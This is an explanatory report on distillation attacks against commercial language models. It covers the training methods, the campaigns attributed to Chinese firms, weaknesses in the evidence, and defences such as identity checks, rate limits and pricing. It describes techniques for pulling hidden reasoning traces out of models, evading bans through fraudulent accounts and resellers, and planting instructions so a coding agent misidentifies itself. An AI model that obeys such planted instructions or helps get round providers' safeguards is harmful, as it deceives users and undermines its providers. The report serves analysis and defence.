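# Defending AI models against distillation through repeated queries: technical and legal means

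## How a model can be copied through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and academic researchers routinely distil other people's models. The practice becomes contentious when a competitor, or a buyer the model's owner has barred, does it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its response) with the company's Claude models to three Chinese laboratories.

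In query-based extraction, a distiller copies a model's abilities or behaviour through the same interface that paying customers use, without possessing the model itself. This is a problem for providers because they sell access to the same abilities and behaviour they want to protect. Providers and researchers have tried to restrict who gets the answers, detect suspicious customers, make the answers poor training material, and mark them so that a test can later identify a model trained on them. Lawyers have looked for a rule that forbids the copying.

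### Models, weights and APIs

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of 100 tokens to about 75 English words.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the size of a leading model's weights file at several terabytes. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computers can run the model. Most leading providers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive responses. The customer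 opens an account, accepts the terms of service and usually pays by the token.

### From prompts to a trained student

A distiller chooses prompts, collects the teacher model's responses, filters them and trains a student model on those that remain. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) documented each step of a small, cheap case. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, many of them competition mathematics, and sent each one to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking API. For every question they stored the solution and the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer.

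They then discarded most of the data. They dropped failed calls and badly formatted items, ran two smaller models on the remaining questions, and removed any question that either model could solve, which left 24,496. From these they sampled 1,000 across subject areas, favouring long traces. The check against the smaller models needed nothing from Gemini, so a distiller could have run it first and sent fewer than half as many queries.

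The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and alter its weights. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars, not counting the calls to Gemini. On the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 hard problems for American high-school students, Qwen's score rose from 8 correct answers to 15, and to 17 when the team also forced it to reason for longer, compared with 18 for Gemini.

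The test had only thirty problems, but the comparisons within the study are informative. A thousand examples picked at random did much worse than the chosen thousand, and using the full 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen set. Correct answers mattered less than one might expect. The team's grader marked only 53.6% of the solutions in the final set as correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

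### What the student learns to match

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name while working on a different problem, how to squeeze a bulky image or speech recogniser into one small enough to serve many users. A recogniser gives a probability to every possible label, and they saw that the wrong labels carry information too. It may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of showing a garbage truck, yet that figure is many times the one for a carrot. So they trained the small model to reproduce the whole set of probabilities. To make the tiny ones count, they divided the large model's raw scores $z_i$ by a "temperature" $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

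$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher $T$ flattens the distribution. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors. A small network made 146 errors when trained in the normal way, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's flattened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single bias term, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network assigned to that digit on images of other digits.

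In a language model the labels are tokens. Write $c$ for the prompt and the text so far, $V$ for the vocabulary, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ for the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The student minimises

$$-\sum_{a \in V} p_T(a \mid c)\,\log p_S(a \mid c)$$

at each position. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain, this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The loss is lowest when they are identical.

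An outsider can rarely do this. With proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude, *SODA* (2026) notes, the distiller gets generated text and nothing more. The usual substitute is ordinary next-token training on that text. For $n$ prompts $x_i$ with responses $y_i$, the student minimises the loss that Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write out as

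$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \log p_S\big(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\big)$$

The second formula trains the student to raise the probability of the token the teacher wrote at each position. If the teacher gave 70% to one token and 20% to another, the first formula uses both figures, while the second uses only the token that was sampled. When the provider samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, tokens appear in proportion to them, so over enough responses the two objectives agree on average. Text then provides a noisier version of the same training signal, and more exchanges make up part of the difference.

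### The teacher as grader

Distillers also use a teacher model to score the student model's outputs. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a scorer rates each one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer can be someone else's model, accessed through its API.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, built a version that needs only text. For each problem they collected four answers from the teacher and eight attempts from the student. The teacher compared the two groups, drew up between four and twelve weighted criteria, and then judged each attempt against each criterion. An attempt's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

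$$r_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_{i,k}}{\sum_k w_k + \epsilon}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $v_{i,k}$ is 1 if attempt $i$ meets it and 0 if not, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One problem was to find when $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ is divisible by 2024. It never is, because $n^3+3n^2+2n$ equals $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, so the full expression is odd. An attempt that included the factors but not the general argument earned 17 of 22 points. Another, with an invented derivation and a guess of 337, earned 5. When the judge gave a single overall mark instead, the two scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

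With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat as teacher, a small student model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 24.2% to 65.0% on the 2024 AIME. The student's built-in reasoning mode was switched off, so some of that gain may be skill it already had. In a separate comparison with an open-weight teacher, plain training on the teacher's answers raised the same student's score by only 2.5 points, compared with 39 for the grading method. That result may not hold for training on text in general, since s1 did well with a larger student, full reasoning traces and carefully chosen questions.

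A distiller who uses the teacher to grade the student's answers needs access to it for longer, because the student produces new answers as training proceeds. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to avoid this, which *SODA* also describes. The distiller trains a second model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that this model classifies as the teacher's. This requires only stored answers from the teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of chat. But when Hong and colleagues tried the same method on mathematics, it added just over 3 points on the AIME. Song and Zheng warn that a student can closely imitate a teacher's style and still lack its competence, and chat ratings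 are a poor way to detect this.

### What three thousand solved problems contain

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) includes 3,000 mathematics problems in its set of 10,000 prompts. If a distiller collected a worked solution of 600 words, or about 800 tokens, for each problem, the solutions would total 2.4 million tokens. That is roughly ten megabytes of plain text, while a leading model's weights take up several terabytes.

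Suppose one problem asks how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The student receives the question, the working (999, minus 499 multiples of 2 and 199 multiples of 5, plus the 99 multiples of 10, which were subtracted twice) and the answer, 400. It does not receive the probability the teacher gave to a different approach, such as counting numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. It also does not learn how to recover from its own likely mistake, forgetting to add back the 99, because the teacher never made that mistake. The student does not receive the teacher's weights, training data or training methods, and it has no guarantee that the answer is right.

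Seeing the teacher model's working helps a student model a great deal. Jiang's student scored 67.8% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems after training on full solutions, and 31.4% after training on final answers alone. Part of that gap may arise because a student that sees only final answers also learns to skip the working. Providers therefore have a reason to hide the reasoning, and companies with reasoning models typically obscure the full trace from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A distiller can still ask the model to explain its reasoning in the visible answer.

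### Theft, scraping and permitted distillation

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the complete model at once and can run or modify it at will. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot take a whole model. It speeds up or replaces certain phases of training, and the distiller still needs a base model, computing power and people who know how to use them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects to the phrase "model theft" because the teacher model remains a black box and no weights or source code leave the company.

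Distillation more closely resembles website scraping, which also relies on large numbers of automated requests. But a scraper generally copies material the site already holds in order to have that material, whereas a distiller prompts the model to write new text and uses it to reproduce the ability that produced it.

The training can be identical whether or not the teacher's owner has agreed. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers faster and cheaper ones, and other developers do the same to fit a model on a phone or specialise it for one field. A company distilling its own model can also see the model's internal probabilities, which is an advantage. Licences for some open-weight models allow outsiders to distil them, and Toner describes academic distillation of commercial models as largely accepted so long as the result does not compete with the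 original. Even among competitors, the line between legitimate and illegitimate distillation is unclear. Sokhansanj quotes Elon Musk testifying in court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" and a White House official calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

### Capabilities and behaviour

A distiller can copy a model's capabilities, such as solving equations or repairing software, and also its safety behaviour, such as which requests it refuses, what it warns about and which subjects it avoids. The choice of prompts largely decides which of these end up in the training set. The answers to three thousand algebra problems contain no refusals, so they show how the teacher does mathematics but not how it responds to dangerous requests. This is why the Frontier Model Forum worries that capabilities will spread without the accompanying safeguards,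 the training and filters that make a model refuse or limit dangerous help, though experiments are needed to find out whether a student inherits any of them.

Copying can also target the way a model answers, rather than its ability to reason. Anthropic reported that accounts it traced to the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from such topics.

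### One query at a time

Jiang writes that, from the API's side, "a distillation query is indistinguishable from a legitimate one." Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen in distillation traffic, which told the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any bank or consultancy might send the same prompt. A teenager preparing for the AIME might paste in the same problems as Muennighoff and colleagues, and software companies routinely use one model to grade another's output when testing their products. The distiller differs from these customers in what it does with the answers afterwards, on a computer the provider cannot see.

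Anthropic recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability. A small distillation effort is much harder to detect. The thousand exchanges that ended up in s1's training set, if spread over a few weeks, would hardly stand out in the traffic of an ordinary business account.

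## What the known distillation campaigns did

Small distillation efforts can go unnoticed, so the public record covers mostly campaigns large enough to stand out. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described attempts to distill their models. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, and in November, Reuters reported what Chinese researchers and firms had themselves written about the practice.

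### Anthropic's three campaigns

Toner noted in the Senate testimony that Anthropic published the most detailed company disclosure. Anthropic traced the 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or under 700 per account on average. MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, made over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, made just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total.

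DeepSeek targeted Claude's reasoning. It tried to get around hidden reasoning traces by giving Claude a finished response and asking it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that it served as the scorer in reinforcement learning. Anthropic saw synchronised traffic across the accounts, with identical patterns and shared payment methods. It used request metadata, the technical details that accompany a prompt, to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

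Moonshot wanted a wider set of skills: coding, data analysis, computer vision, and using tools and operating a computer over many steps. It used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the operation harder to recognise as a single campaign. Anthropic matched the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot later narrowed its efforts to reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces.

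MiniMax concentrated on programming and tool coordination. Anthropic identified it from metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. This was the only campaign Anthropic caught before the distiller released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also switch on launch day, so this is weak evidence of distillation, but it means a new model needs its protections from the first day.

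Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through networks that resell it through many accounts and hide the real user. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic did not explain how it told these requests apart when it counted exchanges.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI has estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens each. That is far longer than a question and a worked answer. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the estimate in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026). It compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the supervised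 part of training its reasoning model R1, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude".

A third of the three campaigns' combined total would be about 8 to 21 times as large as DeepSeek's R1 dataset, but the campaigns differed greatly in size. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they came to between 1 and 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. The comparison therefore holds for MiniMax but not for DeepSeek.

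### OpenAI's memo and Google's case

In a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately about a year earlier, soon after DeepSeek released R1, when it and Microsoft opened an investigation. The memo said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers to hide their source, and that those employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI also mentioned unauthorised resellers and said that distillers had grown more sophisticated despite its attempts to block them. Most of the activity it saw had ties to China, and some to Russia. Bloomberg's account doesn't give the number of user accounts or exchanges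 involved. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The News carried.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day, describes one case in detail, involving more than 100,000 prompts. Gemini normally shows users a summary of its reasoning. The prompts instructed the model to keep its "thinking content" in the user's main language, in an attempt to get the full trace. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Its systems recognised the attempt in real time, and Google says they protected the traces.

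Google did not say who was behind it. It described extraction attempts by companies and researchers "globally" and named no Chinese firm, although it named Chinese state hackers elsewhere in the same document. Later accounts tend to omit this. Toner's testimony and Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* both attribute the activity in all three disclosures to Chinese AI firms. The Google case is better evidence that distillers come from many places.

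### Six companies and their teachers

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

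The advisory describes several tactics that the companies had not reported. Distillers spread their requests over the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one interface), and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. They also check the quality of the answers for signs that a provider has tampered with them, which could reveal the altered responses that the agencies advise sending to suspected distillers.

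The agencies accuse Moonshot of using data from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2 and a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. They write that Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models at software engineering, customer-service dialogue and creating images and characters, and that StepFun targeted coding and agentic work for its Step 4 model. They also say Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, which Stan (2026) also reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

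MiniMax staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and review the company's own software, and planted instructions to try to get the agent to identify itself as a MiniMax product. Anthropic sells Claude Code for writing software, so if its count of 13 million exchanges includes this work, some of them began as ordinary engineering by a barred customer. They could still have ended up as training data, because a company that keeps its logs has a record of every prompt and answer. Lawfare calls such logs a by-product that powers distillation in China.

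### Teachers newer than their students

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3, a general-purpose model, and R1, which is built on V3. Several of the twelve did not exist for most of that time. The table lists the public release dates of the newer teacher models beside those of DeepSeek's models.

| Month | Teachers on the agencies' list | DeepSeek releases |
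|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | | V3-0324 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1-0528 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 as it updated the models, so R1-0528 could have learned from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews, and V3.1 from Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before V3.1, which left little time to collect their answers and train on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as V3.2-Exp, so of the versions in the table, only the December 2025 release of V3.2 could plausibly have learned from it.

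The campaign's reported dates remain a problem, because nobody could have collected answers from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 without access before their release. The simplest explanation is that the campaign ran several months longer than the agencies wrote, or that the agencies merged lists from different periods.

MiniMax's entry has a similar gap. Its M2 model came out in October 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro, one of the teacher models listed in the entry, which came out in November. In this case, though, MiniMax released an update, M2.1, in December, which fits the agencies' date of "late 2025".

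This matters most for the agencies' widely reported claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure comes from the technical report on the first V3, so only teacher models available by December 2024 could have affected it. Of the models the agencies list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small variant qualify. The list omits OpenAI's o1, although Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that R1 seemed to rival o1's reasoning. DeepSeek may well have distilled o1 or other models before R1, as OpenAI suspected, but the agencies' list provides little evidence of it.

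Other entries look careless. OpenAI has not used the names "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which probably refer to versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Moonshot's eighteen teachers include both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model. They also include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that people can query without an OpenAI account. Such slips make the lists a poor guide to which model supplied which data and when, though they do not clear the companies.

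### What Chinese documents describe

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne published, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In many of these, the distillers describe their own methods.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025 a team at Alibaba itself reported training its smaller Qwen models on non-Chinese text that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written, which the team first improved and graded. Staff of the delivery company Meituan worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong on another paper, published in February 2026. They had GPT-4o draw up plans for teams of AI agents that solve programming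 problems, and used the plans to teach a smaller model how to organise such teams.

The authors published these methods openly, so nobody has to infer from traffic what the answers were for. Five thousand answers are only about a thirtieth of the exchanges in DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest Anthropic reported. A provider looking for millions of requests would miss them. Reuters also found Chinese companies selling or building software to automate distillation, and specialist workers preparing the material, so the practice reaches well beyond the six companies the agencies named.

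A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because an expensive American model has to answer a hard question only once, and a Chinese team can then keep the answer and reuse it. The number of exchanges with the American model therefore does not show how many models are eventually trained on its answers. The Center for a New American Security adds that once one Chinese developer has trained a model this way, others can distil that model freely, and the American provider will see none of those queries.

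The documents do not show that the researchers used false accounts, and academic work with GPT-4o is quite different from a covert campaign. Government papers encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but Reuters found no instruction to distil American models in particular. The documents offer little support for the agencies' phrase about government awareness.

### The replies

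China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry had said in July that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, but the article gives no examples.

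The charge of double standards has better support in Elon Musk's testimony that AI companies generally distil one another. According to Sokhansanj, Musk said this at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, where he also acknowledged that his company xAI, which makes Grok, had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent. The agencies list Grok among the victims.

Both replies concern distillation itself. The American complaint is also about false identities, resellers and access from a country where the provider does not sell, and the ministry's statement, as reported, does not address those points. Chinese officials went slightly further in private talks in Chengdu in July 2026. They defended distillation as standard practice but told their American counterparts they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete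 commitment.

### Who can check the evidence

Chen and Li complain that the advisory gives no evidence, and they have a point about DeepSeek and Moonshot. The agencies list teacher models and skills for both companies, but they don't give the number of accounts or exchanges or explain how they linked the traffic to either company. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) nonetheless calls the advisory the government's most detailed public accounting to date. Anthropic did describe its methods, and the match with named researchers would be hard to explain away if outsiders could see it, but the company has kept the records private. It has a good reason, since publishing them would expose customers and show distillers how they were detected, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's word.

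Anthropic also has something to gain, because it competes with the companies it accuses and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. OpenAI sent its memo to a committee of Congress whose chairman was already accusing Chinese companies of theft. The reports may still be accurate, and they agree on the use of intermediaries and attempts to obtain reasoning traces. Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms in some cases. That would corroborate its account, but it does not name the partners or the cases.

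Some apparent further confirmation comes from the same sources. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. During a seven-month investigation, they questioned American companies about using Chinese models and collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Those records can show who adopted the models but little about how DeepSeek or Moonshot trained them. On the training, the committees cite federal findings, including the September advisory. They also received classified briefings that outsiders cannot examine.

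The evidence for large-scale, disguised access is much stronger than the evidence for what that access achieved. Lawfare reports that even OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

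## Limiting who can query and how much

A provider decides who may open an account, how much each account may use and what it charges for that use. Every campaign described so far had to get past these controls. Honest customers face them too, so a provider has to weigh the burden each control puts on those customers.

### Whom to admit

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies had been using it through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an excluded country, wherever the organisation operates. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* listed Alibaba among the firms possibly affected.

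Seven months later, according to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba began the largest distillation campaign the company had seen. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports the figures from a letter to two senators: 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. An ownership rule keeps out a company that signs up under its own name, but these operators used fraudulent accounts.

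Identity checks are meant to counter accounts opened under false names. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, customers may have to show a passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie if they want certain capabilities or are selected by a routine check. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI has a similar check for organisations that want its most advanced models. Singh reported in the *Business Standard* that it requires an identity document from a supported country and that each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Verifying 20,000 organisations within 90 days would therefore require 20,000 documents.

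The price of forged documents gives a rough estimate of what it would cost to get past this obstacle. In *Web fraud enters a new age*, Fadilpašić (2026) found complete fake identities on sale from $200, which would be the whole cost for a distiller who needs one account. If each of the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign had needed one, the total would have been about $5 million, or 17 cents per exchange. A company of Alibaba's size could afford that total, which is close to DeepSeek's published training cost for V3.

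Anthropic has also tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says are the routes people most commonly exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. Such programmes tend to offer cheap use, or access that ordinary customers lack, to people with little track record, which makes them attractive to distillers.

Only a US government restriction has shut out every user. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, and in response Anthropic disabled them worldwide until the department lifted the controls at the end of the month. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they prevented everyone from using the models.

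### Accounts, limits and days

Once a provider has admitted a customer, it can set a rate limit, a cap on how much one account may query in a given time. The number of examples a distiller can collect is then bounded by

$$N \le A \times r \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $A$ the number of accounts, $r$ the daily limit per account and $D$ the number of days. The right-hand side is the distiller's query budget, the number of calls it can make. The training set is usually smaller, because distillers throw many answers away.

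Anthropic gave no dates for the three campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, so their daily query rates are unknown. The campaigns averaged about 667 exchanges per account, which is 22 a day over a month but fewer than two a day over a year. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 1.8 per account per day if spread over a year and a reseller network of 20,000 accounts. To prevent that with a rate limit alone, a provider would need a cap below two a day, which no paying customer would accept.

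The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A person chatting with Claude could easily send that many messages in an afternoon. A coding agent calls the model separately for each step and can pass 26 calls before it finishes one task. If Anthropic had capped every account at ten exchanges a day, the operators would have needed 115 days to collect as much with the same accounts, or about 64,000 accounts to finish in 45 days.

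Distillers organise their traffic differently, which averages across them hide. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic called hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account. At 26 exchanges a day each, a thousand accounts would have needed more than four months to make that many. A cap would have hurt Moonshot much more than Alibaba, although Moonshot could have opened more accounts.

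### How few examples a narrow skill needs

A distiller who wants one skill may need only a few thousand exchanges. The s1 team trained on 1,000 examples, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used about 5,000 answers. Jiang writes that "a few thousand API queries costing tens of dollars" can replicate a model's capabilities, though the experiments in *DistillGuard* used 10,000 prompts.

These numbers apply to students that were already good. The s1 training may have drawn out ability that Qwen already had. Training a weaker student, or teaching a skill the student lacks, could take many more examples. But open-weight models that make good students are free to download, so a distiller has no reason to start with a weak one.

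The table shows how long each collection would take if every account were limited to 26 exchanges a day, the average in the Alibaba campaign.

| Exchanges needed | One account | Ten accounts | 25,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (s1's final training set) | 39 days | 4 days | under a day |
| 5,000 (the answers from o1) | 193 days | 20 days | under a day |
| 10,000 (Jiang's prompts) | 385 days | 39 days | under a day |
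| 59,029 (every question sent for s1) | 6 years | 228 days | under a day |
| 28.8 million (the Alibaba campaign) | 3,000 years | 300 years | 45 days |

A small research group could open ten accounts without a reseller. Within weeks, it would have enough responses to train a model in a narrow skill, even under a query limit strict enough to drive away most programmers.

Using the teacher model as a grader takes more calls. If every step takes one call, Hong and colleagues' method needs 13 for each problem (four answers, a list of criteria and eight judgements). That is 13,000 calls for one pass through 1,000 problems, and training usually involves several passes. Anthropic says some distillers also collect tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning. Rate limits slow this kind of work considerably, and the delay matters because the teacher may be out of date by the time the student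 is ready.

A rate limit stops a distiller who wants millions of exchanges but has only a handful of accounts. It slows a campaign that concentrates its traffic, as Moonshot's did, and one that needs to query the teacher model throughout training. It makes almost no difference to a network with tens of thousands of accounts, or to someone who wants only a few thousand good answers.

Much stronger defences would still let distillers collect small datasets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that a set of new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A 99% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would leave 288,000 exchanges, nearly five times as many as the s1 team collected. The cut would be a serious loss for a company trying to reproduce Claude's abilities across the board, but the remaining exchanges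 would be plenty for one trying to improve a model at competition mathematics.

### What to charge

Higher prices also hurt large campaigns more than small ones. If a provider charged $10 per million tokens and each exchange used 9,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert estimates, a thousand exchanges would cost $90 to $250, and 28.8 million would cost $2.6 million to $7.2 million. At ten times that price, a thousand exchanges would still cost no more than $2,500, but many small firms would stop using the model.

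Flat-rate subscriptions weaken the effect of price, because a subscriber pays nothing extra for each answer until the allowance runs out. Someone who uses the whole allowance pays a tenth as much per answer as someone who uses a tenth of it. This is one reason the NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to compare each subscription's price with its use, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum. Charging by the token would end this discount for distillers, but also for programmers who subscribe because they use the model all day.

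The various controls work better together. If it costs $K$ to set up an account, which survives for $L$ days at $r$ exchanges a day, and each answer costs $p$, a distiller pays at least

$$\frac{K}{rL} + p$$

per exchange. An identity check raises $K$, a rate limit lowers $r$, and faster bans shorten $L$. With a $200 identity, 26 exchanges a day and 45 days of use, the first term is 17 cents. If the provider bans each account after a week, it rises to $1.10. A campaign the size of Alibaba's would then need about 158,000 identities, at a cost of roughly $32 million before paying for any answers. A thousand examples would need six identities and cost $1,200.

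OpenAI says it bans linked groups of several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. A provider can't ban an account for distillation until it recognises what the account is doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, traces one campaign back to the first week of July, so some of the campaign's accounts may have worked for weeks.

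A provider can also give new accounts a low usage limit and raise it as they build up a payment history. This reduces how much a short-lived account can collect without restricting established customers. It mainly hurts start-ups that need a lot of capacity in their first week.

### Cloud platforms and resellers

Customers can reach the same model through the developer's API, cloud platforms and aggregators. If each of four routes allows 100 exchanges a day, one customer can make 400. A provider can enforce a single limit only if every route tells it who the customer is, and the NSA, CISA and FBI write that some aggregators automatically obscure this information. To the provider, an aggregator with 10,000 users can look like one large customer. A cap high enough to keep the aggregator in business would not restrain any of its users.

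Contracts can require intermediaries to check identities, apply the same regional bans as the provider, and give each user a stable identifier so the provider can count each user's queries. OpenAI moved in this direction with usage policies, effective 20 November 2026, that require approval for any service that resells access to its models. Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) describes these policies and a cap, introduced around 2 November, on how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card.

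Unauthorised resellers sign no such contract. In China their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and Uren reports prices as much as 70 to 90% below the official ones. Resellers can charge less partly because they use free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several people. Providers can limit both practices by giving new accounts less free use and setting subscription allowances closer to what one person needs.

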